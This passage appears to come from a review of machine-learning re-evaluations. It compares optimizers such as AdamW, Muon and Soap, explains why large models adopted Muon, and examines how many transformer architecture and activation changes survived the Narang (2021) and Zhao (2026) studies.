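Sophia's case is different, because its inventors did tune the learning rate of their AdamW baseline. Training code normally shuffles its texts so that each batch is a random mixture, but theirs shuffled them incompletely, and the texts on each machine were correlated. This made training unstable at high learning rates. The best rate they found for AdamW was therefore much lower than the best rate with properly shuffled data, which weakened the baseline. Wen and colleagues think the lower quality of the training data was probably a second reason for the low rate. Three of the four people who wrote the re-evaluation, Hall, Liang and Ma, had also helped to invent Sophia.

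In the new tests, Sophia did slightly worse than AdamW in the smallest runs and slightly better as models or data grew. Schlotthauer and colleagues tried 365 combinations of settings for each pairing of optimizer and architecture on models with 50 million parameters, then compared the optimizers on models with up to 2.7 billion. AdamW had the lowest final loss when every text was new, while Sophia had the lowest when the model saw the same texts five times. AdamW scored best on the benchmarks in both cases. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

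### A benchmark with a different ranking

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, a similar study done at the same time, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ranked the optimizers differently. They trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. In their largest models, AdEMAMix came first and MARS second, well ahead of the rest. Soap beat AdamW in runs up to about the compute-optimal length, but AdamW overtook it in longer ones. Lion, which had improved with larger batches in small models, fell behind.

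Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so the two studies disagree mainly about whether MARS or the matrix-based methods are better. Wen and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to batch size. Small batches give noisy gradients, so methods that average out noise have more to gain. Large batches already have little noise, so a better direction for each step matters more. Semenov and colleagues' most heavily tuned runs used batches of roughly 20,000 and 130,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

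This explanation may work for AdEMAMix, but it doesn't fit MARS. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved as batches grew. It ranked second at 720 million parameters with batches of a million tokens, where noise should matter least.

Differences in tuning are a more convincing explanation. For their largest models, Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, which they carried over from smaller models without retuning them for every optimizer. Wen and colleagues generally found that rates between 0.004 and 0.008 worked best at 520 million parameters. When Semenov and colleagues tested a range of learning rates on a model of 124 million parameters, Soap and a version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest rate tested, so their optimum may have been higher still. MARS performed about equally well across the whole range. A narrow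 range of learning rates would therefore have hurt the matrix-based methods more than MARS. Neither study reran the other's comparison with its own settings, so this remains an inference.

Pagliardini is also the lead inventor of AdEMAMix, so its first place is weaker evidence than it would be from an outside group. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) provides more independent evidence from a new round of AlgoPerf, which added a language-modelling task and required each of the 13 entries to use a single configuration for all nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW won again (two of its inventors helped to write the report, although the rules were fixed). An entry labelled AdEMAMix came second, but it was effectively AdamW. The slow average that distinguishes AdEMAMix never took effect, because the submitters had set it to phase in over 500,000 steps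 and the tasks lasted between about 8,000 and 113,000.

An entry that did use the slow average finished twelfth. It reached the language-modelling target in 27% of the allowed time, compared with 38% for the baseline, but did badly on other tasks. This gives some outside support for AdEMAMix's advantage in language modelling, but its settings carry over poorly to other kinds of network.

In the same round, Kasimbeg and colleagues measured how much each of four optimizers depends on tuning. They tried 100 configurations of each and scored them by the time allowed divided by the time needed, averaged over the tasks. Muon scored higher than NAdamW when each used its best configuration for each task (1.97 against 1.51), but slightly lower when each used one configuration for all tasks (0.93 against 0.99).

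*OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters. No optimizer was best on every criterion, and rankings changed with model size, text length and task type. Matrix-based methods carried over most reliably to new architectures and tasks, but each step took substantially more compute.

### The count

The count below covers the ten rivals that Wen and colleagues tested, and each level has its own rule.

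- A rival replicates if its final loss was below AdamW's at all four Chinchilla ratios in the models of 520 million parameters. Sophia, which they tested in fewer settings, counts as a failure because it showed no significant speedup.
- It transfers if Semenov and colleagues, with other code and data, also name it among the reliable optimizers that would be beneficial at scale.
- It holds at scale if its speedup was still at least 1.2 at 1.2 billion parameters.
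- It is adopted if it appears among the disclosed optimizers of the 28 top-scoring language models in *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025), all of which are variants of Adam, AdamW or Muon.

| Level | Passes out of ten | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Replicates | 7 | NAdamW, MARS, Cautious AdamW, Muon, Scion, Kron, Soap |
| Transfers | 2 | MARS, Muon |
| Holds at scale | 0 | Only NAdamW, Muon and Soap had a test at this size |
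| Adopted | 1 | Muon |

Some of the seven optimizers at the first level beat AdamW by very little. Cautious AdamW's lead at the highest Chinchilla ratio was 0.003, which is too small a difference for Wen and colleagues to have changed a setting during tuning. Rerunning a model with a new seed can change the result by more than that. If the rule required an average speedup above 1.1, only the four matrix-based methods would pass.

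The zero at the third level depends on the threshold, since all three rivals tested at that size kept a speedup of about 1.1. *SNOO* (2025) describes an optimizer that periodically applies an extra momentum step on top of AdamW. It reports larger speedups, of 1.2 to 2.75, in runs of up to 10²³ arithmetic operations, after tuning each optimizer's settings separately. These measurements come from the optimizer's inventors. A closely related optimizer with the same two-level design finished last in the 2026 round of AlgoPerf, though that contest has a different goal, since it rewards a single configuration across many tasks.

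Measured speed also doesn't explain which of AdamW's rivals developers chose for large models. In the longest runs at 520 million parameters, the final loss was 2.899 with Soap and 2.900 with both Muon and Kron.

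## Why did large models adopt Muon when tests found a small gain?

Although Muon nearly tied with Soap and Kron, several companies chose it rather than the other two for models more than a thousand times larger than those tested. The reasons largely concern what Muon does to a gradient and the computing resources this requires.

### How Muon updates a matrix

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024 and tested it on small language models. It updates the weight matrices inside the network, while AdamW usually continues to handle the embeddings, the output matrix and the normalization weights. Muon first adds each new gradient matrix G to a running momentum matrix M:

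M ← μM + G, with μ usually 0.95

A matrix can stretch some input directions more than others, and its singular values measure how much. If a few directions dominate M, an update proportional to M changes the network's weights mostly along those few. Muon therefore makes all the singular values nearly equal without changing the directions. A square matrix whose singular values all equal 1 is called orthogonal.

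Computing this exactly is slow, so Muon uses the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries to get X, and then usually repeats this step five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750, c = 2.0315

Each singular value s becomes a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵. A small value more than triples at each step until it gets close to 1, and then it hovers there.

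Take a momentum matrix with rows (11, 9) and (9, 11). It turns the input (1, 1) into (20, 20), a strength of 20, and the input (1, −1) into (2, −2), a strength of 2. Dividing by 20.1 and iterating gives:

| Iteration | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 1.109 | 0.989 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 1.097 | 1.103 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.709 |

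The strong direction starts ten times stronger than the weak one, but after five iterations the two are about equal. The update matrix has rows (0.705, −0.003) and (−0.003, 0.705). If the original gradient were the first of a run, AdamW would move all four weights by the same amount, because all four gradient entries are positive, and its update would have no effect on the input (1, −1). Muon amplifies a weak direction whether it carries a rare but useful signal or only noise from the batch.

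### Two measurements of the gain

The main claim for Muon in larger models comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that the original version lost its lead over AdamW as models and data grew, because some weights became too large. They added weight decay and rescaled the update O of each matrix according to its numbers of rows and columns, A and B:

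W ← W − η(0.2 · √max(A, B) · O + λW)

The rescaling makes Muon's updates about as large as AdamW's for matrices of every shape, so Muon can reuse AdamW's learning rate and weight decay. In this form, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's training compute to reach the same loss, a speedup of about 1.9 times. Wen and colleagues measured a much smaller gain in models of similar size.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
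|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | 0.1 to 1.2 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 22 to 26 | 20 to 160 |
| AdamW's settings | Grid search | Search, one setting at a time |
| Muon's settings | Reused from AdamW | Own search |
| Speedup | About 1.9 | About 1.1 at 1.2 billion |

A weak AdamW baseline may explain part of the difference. Moonshot's learning rates were between 0.0008 and 0.001, several times lower than the rates that worked best for Wen and colleagues. But Muon ran at the same low rates, so it isn't clear that they hurt AdamW more.

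The two studies agree more closely on the trend. Moonshot's fitted curves for the loss at compute C are 2.506 × C^(−0.052) for Muon and 2.608 × C^(−0.054) for AdamW. AdamW's curve falls slightly faster, so Muon's saving shrinks as compute grows, although a difference of 0.002 in the exponent is too small for a confident forecast.

Wen and colleagues fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and a Chinchilla ratio of 1. This is weak evidence of a reversal because it extrapolates almost sixfold from their largest model. The measured gain is also already close to zero, so a small error in the fit can change its sign. Their benchmark results at 1.2 billion parameters are more reliable. After 193 billion tokens, Muon averaged 66.98% and AdamW 67.15%, so Muon's lower loss had brought no visible benefit on the benchmarks.

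Moonshot also trained two mixture-of-experts models that differed only in their optimizer. Each had 15 billion parameters, with about 2 billion active for any one token. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon model led on ten of eleven benchmarks, by 0.2 points on a test of general knowledge and by 7.9 on a programming test. However, the comparison came about a fifth of the way through a planned 5.7 trillion tokens, before the learning rate had finished falling, and rankings can still change as it falls further.

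### Which large models use it

Wen and colleagues named only one large model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025), as a notable exception to AdamW's dominance. Other large models followed in 2026.

| Model | Developer | Change to Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | Shrinks query and key weights when attention scores grow too large |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | Separate update for each attention head |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Ten iterations in two stages |
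| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Separate update for each attention head |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | Separate update for each head's queries and keys |

DeepSeek trained the larger version of DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, Muon updates most of the network. The first eight iterations use the coefficients given above, and the last two use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which bring the singular values almost exactly to 1. For example, a value of 1.1 becomes 1.009 and then 1.000. DeepSeek did not need Kimi K2's clipping because the model's attention layers normalize queries and keys, which keeps the scores from exploding.

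DeepSeek kept Muon for its next model, so Muon has reached the fifth level of survival, retention. In that model, DeepSeek split the query matrix, which holds the weights of many attention heads, so that each head has its own update. Ordinary Muon equalizes directions across all the heads together, even though they may learn quite different things. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the split version worked better than ordinary Muon and cites GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as further confirmation. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) reports that Microsoft has also adopted Muon for the hidden layers of MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

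These models show that Muon can train very large networks, but, as with SwiGLU, they don't show that it beats the alternative. In describing its optimizer, DeepSeek cites faster convergence and better stability without comparing it against AdamW.

### Why developers might prefer it anyway

The best-supported explanation is batch size. Developers split each batch across thousands of chips, so a larger batch lets them use more chips at once and finish in fewer steps. DeepSeek's batches reached 94.4 million tokens, whereas the best batch in the AdamW search that Wen and colleagues describe in detail was about half a million.

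In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tested larger batches at the chip company NVIDIA. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 3 trillion tokens, first with AdamW and then with Muon at three batch sizes.

| | AdamW, 25M tokens | Muon, 25M | Muon, 50M | Muon, 75M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate steps | 120,000 | 120,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4% | 73.7% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
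| Coding average | 62.2% | 62.2% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Mathematics average | 79.7% | 82.5% | 81.6% | 81.5% |
| Commonsense average | 81.9% | 82.4% | 82.3% | 82.6% |

Muon roughly matched or beat AdamW with a third as many steps. This would barely count as a gain when measured in tokens, as in the previous section's tests, but it could shorten training considerably for a company with enough chips. Khona and colleagues report that AdamW got worse as batches grew, while Muon continued to perform well at batches of up to 100 million tokens. They suspect that AdamW's average of squared gradients becomes unreliable when the gradients contain little noise, but they did not test this.

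The NVIDIA comparison has weaknesses. Khona and colleagues matched the sizes of the optimizers' updates instead of tuning each optimizer separately. The runs with larger batches also began with small batches and increased them gradually, an advantage the AdamW run in the table did not have. In a 72-billion-parameter model, Muon with double the batch size scored higher in coding (63.5% to 59.0%) but lower in mathematics (80.8% to 84.0%).

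Mixture-of-experts models make the batch problem worse. In the larger DeepSeek-V4, each token goes to 6 of 384 experts in a layer, so even with perfect balance, a batch of 94.4 million tokens gives each expert only about 1.5 million. Giving the experts reasonable batches therefore requires enormous ones for the attention layers, which process every token. Muon's tolerance of large batches would help most there. Wen and colleagues tested only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so their result could be correct but not capture this benefit. Moonshot suggests that mixture-of-experts models may gain more from Muon because the weights that choose the experts end up with more evenly spread singular values. But Muon is designed to spread updates evenly, so this does not show that the model chooses experts better.

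Muon also saves memory. It stores half as many extra numbers as AdamW, which saves up to 4 terabytes in a trillion-parameter model at four bytes per number. This can't be the main reason developers adopted it, since Lion saves as much and no developer of the 28 leading models counted earlier disclosed using Lion. Memory does help explain why developers preferred Muon to Soap, which needs more memory than AdamW. Soap's standard code was also unstable with large batches. It refreshes its rotation only every few steps and leaves out the newest gradient, which made training diverge in an 8-billion-parameter model. After Khona and colleagues fixed this problem and improved how Soap estimates its rotation, Soap slightly outperformed Muon.

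Muon is also convenient to adopt, because a company that has spent years tuning AdamW can keep its learning rates when it switches, as DeepSeek did. But inherited settings can bias comparisons, even between two versions of Muon. Xin tested a variant of Muon that reduces the weight decay as the learning rate falls, using mixture-of-experts models with 2 to 15 million active parameters. With shared settings, the variant appeared to save compute, with a speedup of 1.52×. After Xin tuned both versions separately on the smallest model, the speedup was 1.03×.

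About a tenth of the original gap remained after tuning, and it appeared with all four seeds in the smallest model. It grew from 0.0036 bits per byte of text in the smallest model to 0.0051 in the largest. This growth is uncertain because the larger models were each trained with only one seed, and some of their best settings lay outside the range Xin tried.

Finally, the companies learn from each other. DeepSeek credits Moonshot's paper for the weight decay and the rescaling of updates, and NVIDIA used the same rescaling. The adoptions are therefore not independent tests of Muon. But imitation can't explain why Moonshot adopted Muon first, and DeepSeek reports its own observations about the per-head version.

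Of these explanations, only large batches are supported by a direct test in models of more than 10 billion parameters. Once one company had used Muon successfully, it probably spread so quickly because switching took little effort and the recipes were published.

### New comparisons in late 2026

In the largest of the new comparisons, *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.3, 4, 9 and 15 billion parameters to turn random noise into pictures. They trained each model for 60,000 steps with batches of 4,096 images. They scored quality by the distance between generated and real images in the features of an image-recognition network, so lower is better. Muon improved the best score by 12.9% to 19.1%, and at 15 billion parameters the final scores were 33.5 for Muon and 40.2 for AdamW. The gain persisted in models over ten times larger than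 those of Wen and colleagues, so the shrinking speedup they found may not apply to every kind of network.

But Muon's steps took longer, and AdamW reached intermediate losses sooner in clock time at all four sizes. Muon's calculations and communication took up 41% to 45% of each step. A modified version that runs the Newton–Schulz iteration only on every third step, and a less compute-intensive normalization on the others, cut the time per step by 16% to 24% and kept most of the improvement in image quality.

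Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, separated the effects of data, time and tuning. They used four tasks: training two language models, with 18 and 34 million parameters, and training a small image classifier on two versions of one dataset. For each task, they tried 23 configurations per optimizer, then trained each optimizer's best configuration with five seeds, using the same starting weights for both optimizers. When both had trained on the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs, by an average of 4.8% and 7.0% for the two language models.

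When both optimizers had equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language. Averaged over the run, AdamW's validation loss was 7.0% lower in the smaller language model and 3.4% lower in the larger one. Muon's optimizer step took 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW. Moonshot puts the optimizer's usual share at 1% to 3%. Batch size probably explains much of the difference, because the Newton–Schulz iteration takes the same amount of computation however many tokens are in the batch, and these language models processed only 4,096 tokens per step. The result is a warning for people who train small models on one chip, but it is weak evidence about trillion-parameter models, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge.

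Their tuning results favour AdamW when there is little time to search. With one configuration picked at random, Muon's expected loss was 13.7% above the best available, and AdamW's was 7.5% above it. With ten configurations, the gaps fell to 0.7% and 0.1%.

All these comparisons stop at the end of pretraining, but developers then fine-tune their models for particular tasks. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, pretrained language models of 30 to 600 million parameters in nearly 600 runs and fine-tuned them about 29,000 times. They measured how well each model learned the new task and how much it forgot of its original training. Muon always had the lower pretraining loss, but after fine-tuning it was better only when the amount of pretraining data was small. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining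 tokens per parameter in the smallest model and at 10 in the largest.

Their explanation is that the predictions of models trained with Muon become easier to disturb as the amount of training data grows. They subtract the average score of the wrong tokens from the score of the correct one, then divide by the spread of the wrong scores. If the correct token scores 8 and the wrong ones average 2 with a spread of 2, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio means a random disturbance is less likely to push a wrong token's score above the correct one's. Muon's ratio was higher than AdamW's with little data but lower with a lot, which matches the fine-tuning results. They also proved a similar trend, but only for the first update of a much simpler model, with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

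If the trend continued, AdamW would be the better choice for most large models, which train on far more than 10 tokens per parameter. However, when Liu and colleagues at Moonshot fine-tuned their two 15-billion-parameter models, the version that used Muon for both pretraining and fine-tuning scored highest on all four benchmarks. On a mathematics test, it scored 68.0%, compared with 64.6% for the version that used only AdamW. They tested a single setup with one learning rate schedule and did not measure forgetting, so the result does not settle the question. Neither study covers the long reinforcement learning that developers now add before they release a model.

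## How many transformer changes passed the two large re-evaluations?

Apart from optimizers, most replacements change the network itself, and two large re-evaluations have tested many of these changes. Narang and colleagues compared 51 variants with a standard transformer in 2021, and Zhao and colleagues compared 19 with a newer baseline in May 2026. Both groups concluded that most changes do not help, but the share that passed depends on what counts as passing.

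| Rule | Passed | Tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: lower final loss than the baseline | 15 | 51 | 29% |
| 2021: the same, at equal parameters, operations and speed | 6 | 51 | 12% |
| 2026: accuracy gain above two standard deviations at 1.2 billion parameters | 6 | 19 | 32% |
| 2026: the same, after correction for 19 tests | 2 | 19 | 11% |
| 2026: the same, and stable training at 3 billion parameters | 1 | 19 | 5% |

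The one success in the last row is Softpick, a replacement for softmax, but Zhao and colleagues tested a different formula from the one Softpick's inventors published.

### The 2021 test

Narang and colleagues started from a 223-million-parameter encoder-decoder, a transformer in which one stack of 12 layers processes the input and another stack of 12 generates the output. They pretrained every variant to fill in missing passages in about 34 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned each one on the SuperGLUE language-understanding tests, on summarizing articles, and on answering questions from memory. Separately, they trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German. All variants used the same settings, except that Rezero and Fixup, two initialization schemes, used a different optimizer.

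The baseline's final pretraining loss was 1.838. Fifteen variants reached a lower loss, and the GeLU activation matched the baseline. Nine of the 15 had more parameters, needed more operations or ran more slowly than the baseline. The other six are listed below, with their results against a second baseline that encodes word positions differently.

| Variant | Lead in final loss | Tasks won, out of four | Lead over second baseline |
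|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 0.049 | 4 | 0.059 |
| GeGLU | 0.046 | 4 | 0.058 |
| LiGLU | 0.040 | 3 | 0.049 |
| ReGLU | 0.035 | 4 | 0.033 |
| GLU | 0.024 | 3 | 0.031 |
| RMSNorm | 0.017 | 4 | 0.009 |

These six rows contain only two ideas. Five are gated feed-forward layers that differ in the function inside the gate, and the sixth is RMSNorm. The gated layers also did well against the second baseline. RMSNorm had slightly lower loss than the second baseline and ran slightly faster, but it scored lower on all three fine-tuning tasks. Of the 15 variants that beat the first baseline, 12 also beat the second. The other three had beaten the first baseline by 0.011 or less.

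Higher SuperGLUE scores are weaker evidence of improvement than lower losses here, because the baseline's SuperGLUE score was probably low by chance. The baseline scored 71.7, while a model with GeLU scored 75.8 with the same loss, and a shallower network scored 74.6 with a worse loss.

Narang and colleagues sort the 15 winners into three groups. Eight are small changes: the gated layers, RMSNorm, and two ways of giving the input and output separate word vectors. Three use more resources or run more slowly, such as a mixture of several softmaxes at the output, which ran 36% slower. The last four originated in the codebase that the study used. They are two mixture-of-experts designs and two versions of the Synthesizer, which adds learned attention patterns to the usual comparison of queries and keys.

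The third group made Narang and colleagues suspect that gains depend on details of the implementation. They considered bugs a less likely explanation but couldn't rule them out. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. Shazeer's gated layers may also have benefited from being developed in the codebase used for the test. RMSNorm was developed elsewhere, and it had the smallest lead of the six changes that won at equal compute.

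Mixture of experts, probably the most important idea in the study, also fails the equal-cost rule. The two mixture-of-experts designs had about three and five times as many parameters as the baseline but needed only 5% more operations. The larger one, the Switch Transformer, had the lowest loss of all, 1.758. Developers of large models later adopted the idea because it adds parameters without adding much computation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token (DeepSeek, 2024).

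### Tuning the Universal Transformer

Narang and colleagues kept the settings fixed because they think a useful change should work without special tuning. They made one exception, to see how much tuning could help, for the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly instead of stacking different blocks. Its inventors had reported better results than the standard transformer, but under the shared settings its loss after an eighth of the training was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline.

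The search covered 25 configurations, varying the number of repetitions, the functions inside the block, the width and the learning rate schedule. Only two improved on the loss of 2.40. The better one reached 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap to the baseline. The improvement came mostly from cutting the number of repetitions, the design's defining feature, from 16 to 2, and partly from making the model slightly larger.

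This is fairly good evidence that poor settings were not the Universal Transformer's main problem, although the search was small compared with the 200 trials per task that Greff and colleagues gave each LSTM variant.

### The 2026 test

Zhao and colleagues at Tencent trained each version of a Llama-style model with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens, or about 19 tokens per parameter, which is close to the compute-optimal amount. They judged the versions by average accuracy on twelve benchmarks instead of by loss. Narang and colleagues had already found that loss predicts task scores imperfectly, with rank correlations from 0.69 for question answering to 0.87 for SuperGLUE.

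Zhao and colleagues tested 19 changes against a baseline, which they include in their count of 20 modifications. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations (0.42 points) above the baseline, six scored more than that below it, and seven fell in between. The largest loss, 16 points, came from replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token independently of the others.

They then trained the baseline and 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. The table shows the six nominal gains and two combinations that had smaller gains at 1.2 billion parameters.

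| Change | What it does | Gain at 1.2 billion (points) | Gain at 3 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Allows attention weights of exactly zero | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Normalizes before attention but after the feed-forward layer | 0.67 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Normalizes queries and keys | 0.53 | 1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes before and after each sub-layer | 0.51 | 0.99 |
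| ReLU² | Squares the output of ReLU, without a gate | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Lets some heads lower the scores in others | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| QK-Norm and GeGLU | Combines the two | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Selective Attention and QK-Norm | Combines the two | 0.23 | 1.18 |

### Do two gains really survive correction?

After a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests, Zhao and colleagues count two significant gains, Softpick and HybridNorm. They treat the baseline's standard deviation of 0.21 points as exact, but they estimated it from only three runs, which can easily give a value that is far too low.

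Softpick also had three runs, and all of them beat all three baseline runs. A t-test, which allows for the uncertain spread, gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplied by 19, that is about 0.10, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. HybridNorm had a single run at this size. The equivalent test divides its gain by the expected spread of the difference between one run and the average of three:

t = 0.67 / (0.21 × √(1 + 1/3)) ≈ 2.8

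With only two degrees of freedom, this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11 before any correction. On this stricter calculation, neither gain is statistically significant after the Bonferroni correction. Softpick's gain is still likely to be real, since that correction is cautious, but HybridNorm's could easily be luck.

The study's main text says the three seeds changed both the starting weights and the data order, while the appendix says the data order was fixed. If it was fixed, the noise floor could also somewhat understate the true spread.

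### What happened at 3 billion parameters

Training failed for three of the 12 changes. HybridNorm failed with all three seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500, so bad luck is probably not the cause. The seven other candidates in the table all finished training and beat the baseline. Between the two sizes, Softpick fell from first place to sixth, and the combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU rose from sixth to first. The published scores give a rank correlation of −0.43 between the sizes, though Zhao and colleagues report −0.27. With only seven methods, neither correlation is reliably different from zero.

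Zhao and colleagues take the seven positive results as a sign that a test at 1.2 billion parameters can show whether a change helps, though not which change helps most. But all seven gains are measured against the same single baseline run, so they are not independent confirmations. The seven scores lie within 0.75 points of each other, not much more than the spread expected from seven reruns of one configuration. The lowest of them is 0.94 points above the baseline.

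All seven changes may help by about the same amount, or the baseline may have had a poor run. If runs vary as little as they did at 1.2 billion parameters, a poor run could explain only part of the gap. It would also help explain why the average gain more than doubled, from 0.50 to 1.17 points. A few more baseline runs would show how much of the gap was due to chance.

The larger models also trained on the same 23 billion tokens, which is fewer than eight per parameter. A change that speeds up early learning would do well in such a test even if its advantage disappeared with more data.

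QK-Norm has the best overall record in the study. It beat the baseline across three seeds at 1.2 billion parameters (p = 0.015 before correction), and the three best models at 3 billion all include it. The result at 1.2 billion was not significant after Bonferroni correction, so a count based on corrected results at that size excludes it.

### Two different Softpicks

Softmax weights always add up to one, so an attention head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere. Many heads put it on the first token, a habit called an attention sink, which goes along with extremely large values inside the network. Such values make it harder to compress a model into low-precision numbers. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, proposed a function that lets a head give no weight to anything:

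Published version: weightᵢ = max(0, e^(xᵢ) − 1) / Σⱼ |e^(xⱼ) − 1|

Zhao and colleagues instead subtracted the average weight from ordinary softmax and set negative results to zero:

Tested version: weightᵢ = max(0, softmax(x)ᵢ − 1/n)

Here x stands for the attention scores and n for the number of tokens. Three small examples show how differently the two functions behave.

| Scores | Softmax | Published Softpick | Tested version |
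|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.79, 0.21, 0 | 0.33, 0, 0 |
| −1, −2, −3 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0, 0 |

With the published function, a head can switch off when all its scores are negative. The tested version depends only on the differences between scores, as softmax does, so a head switches off only when every token has the same score. In that case the published function would average the tokens evenly. Zhao and colleagues call their version the "rectified softmax" variant from the original paper, but the rectified variant Zuhri and colleagues describe drops negative scores and rescales the rest to add up to one.

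The inventors' own results are also less favourable than the re-evaluation suggests. Zhao and colleagues mention only the tests at up to 340 million parameters, where Softpick eliminated attention sinks and its training loss was 0.004 above softmax's. Zuhri and colleagues also trained models with 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, the gap in loss grew to 0.12, and Softpick's accuracy was 2.5 to 5.9 points lower on all four benchmarks. They suspect that too many heads switch off. At the end of training, 21% of the heads in the larger model produced almost nothing for nearly every token, compared with 9% in the smaller one. They trained Softpick with the same settings as softmax, so tuning might help.

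The published version of Softpick failed at 1.8 billion parameters in its inventors' own tests, while a different function did well at 1.2 and 3 billion. The second result may be a useful discovery, but it does not replicate the first paper's findings.

The test of HybridNorm has a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues normalized the input to attention, whereas *HybridNorm* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) normalizes the queries, keys and values inside attention. Zhuo and colleagues had also tried the simpler layout in models with 550 million parameters, where its perplexity was 20.15, compared with 20.00 for their full method and 20.30 for the standard layout. Their full method also trained stably with 29 layers, one more than the 3-billion-parameter model that failed, although the 29-layer model was much smaller. The failure is therefore not good evidence against HybridNorm as published.

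However, HybridNorm's advantage depends on how the weights are initialized. Zhuo and colleagues found that HybridNorm was slightly worse than the standard layout, with a perplexity of 20.44 against 20.29, under the initialization that suited the standard layout best.

### Other reasons for caution

Zhao and colleagues did not tune any model separately, including the baseline. Their learning rate of 0.0003 is less than a tenth of the rates that Wen and colleagues found best for models half the size. Some of the gains might therefore shrink against a better-tuned baseline.

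According to the text, sigmoid attention lost about 42 points on one benchmark and 3 to 8 on each of the other eleven, which would lower the average by at most 11 points. The main table shows a drop of 16. Sigmoid attention clearly failed either way, but this inconsistency makes the task-by-task explanation of the failure unreliable.

They say that DeepSeek-V3 uses Hyper-Connections, which replace the single residual path with several, but DeepSeek's own report gives a formula with plain residual addition. They also suggest that the method may need a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, 671 billion parameters, to work, but Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, tested it on language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

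The pass rate also depends on which changes were tested. Zhao and colleagues added four changes (Sandwich Norm, HybridNorm, ReLU² and gated attention) because their list had too few activation and normalization changes compared with the 2021 study. Three of those four were among the six nominal gains. Without the additions, three of 15 changes would have shown nominal gains, or 20% instead of 32%.

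## Which new activation functions and normalization layers lasted?

Activation functions and normalization layers accounted for all six changes that beat the baseline at equal compute in 2021, and for four of the six nominal gains in 2026. Most other proposals for these two components failed. Most of the activation functions that lasted multiply two signals. The normalization layers that lasted mainly help by making training more stable, which a comparison of final losses can miss.

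### From ReLU to gated units

ReLU's rivals smooth its corner at zero or let some negative values through:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(βx), usually with β = 1

Mish(x) = x · tanh(ln(1 + eˣ))

ELU(x) = x if x > 0, otherwise eˣ − 1

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. SELU multiplies the positive half of ELU by about 1.05 and the negative half by about 1.76.

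| Function | x = −3 | x = −1 | x = 1 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | −0.004 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 3.00 |
| Swish | −0.14 | −0.27 | 0.73 | 2.86 |
| Mish | −0.15 | −0.30 | 0.87 | 2.99 |
| ELU | −0.95 | −0.63 | 1 | 3 |
| SELU | −1.67 | −1.11 | 1.05 | 3.15 |

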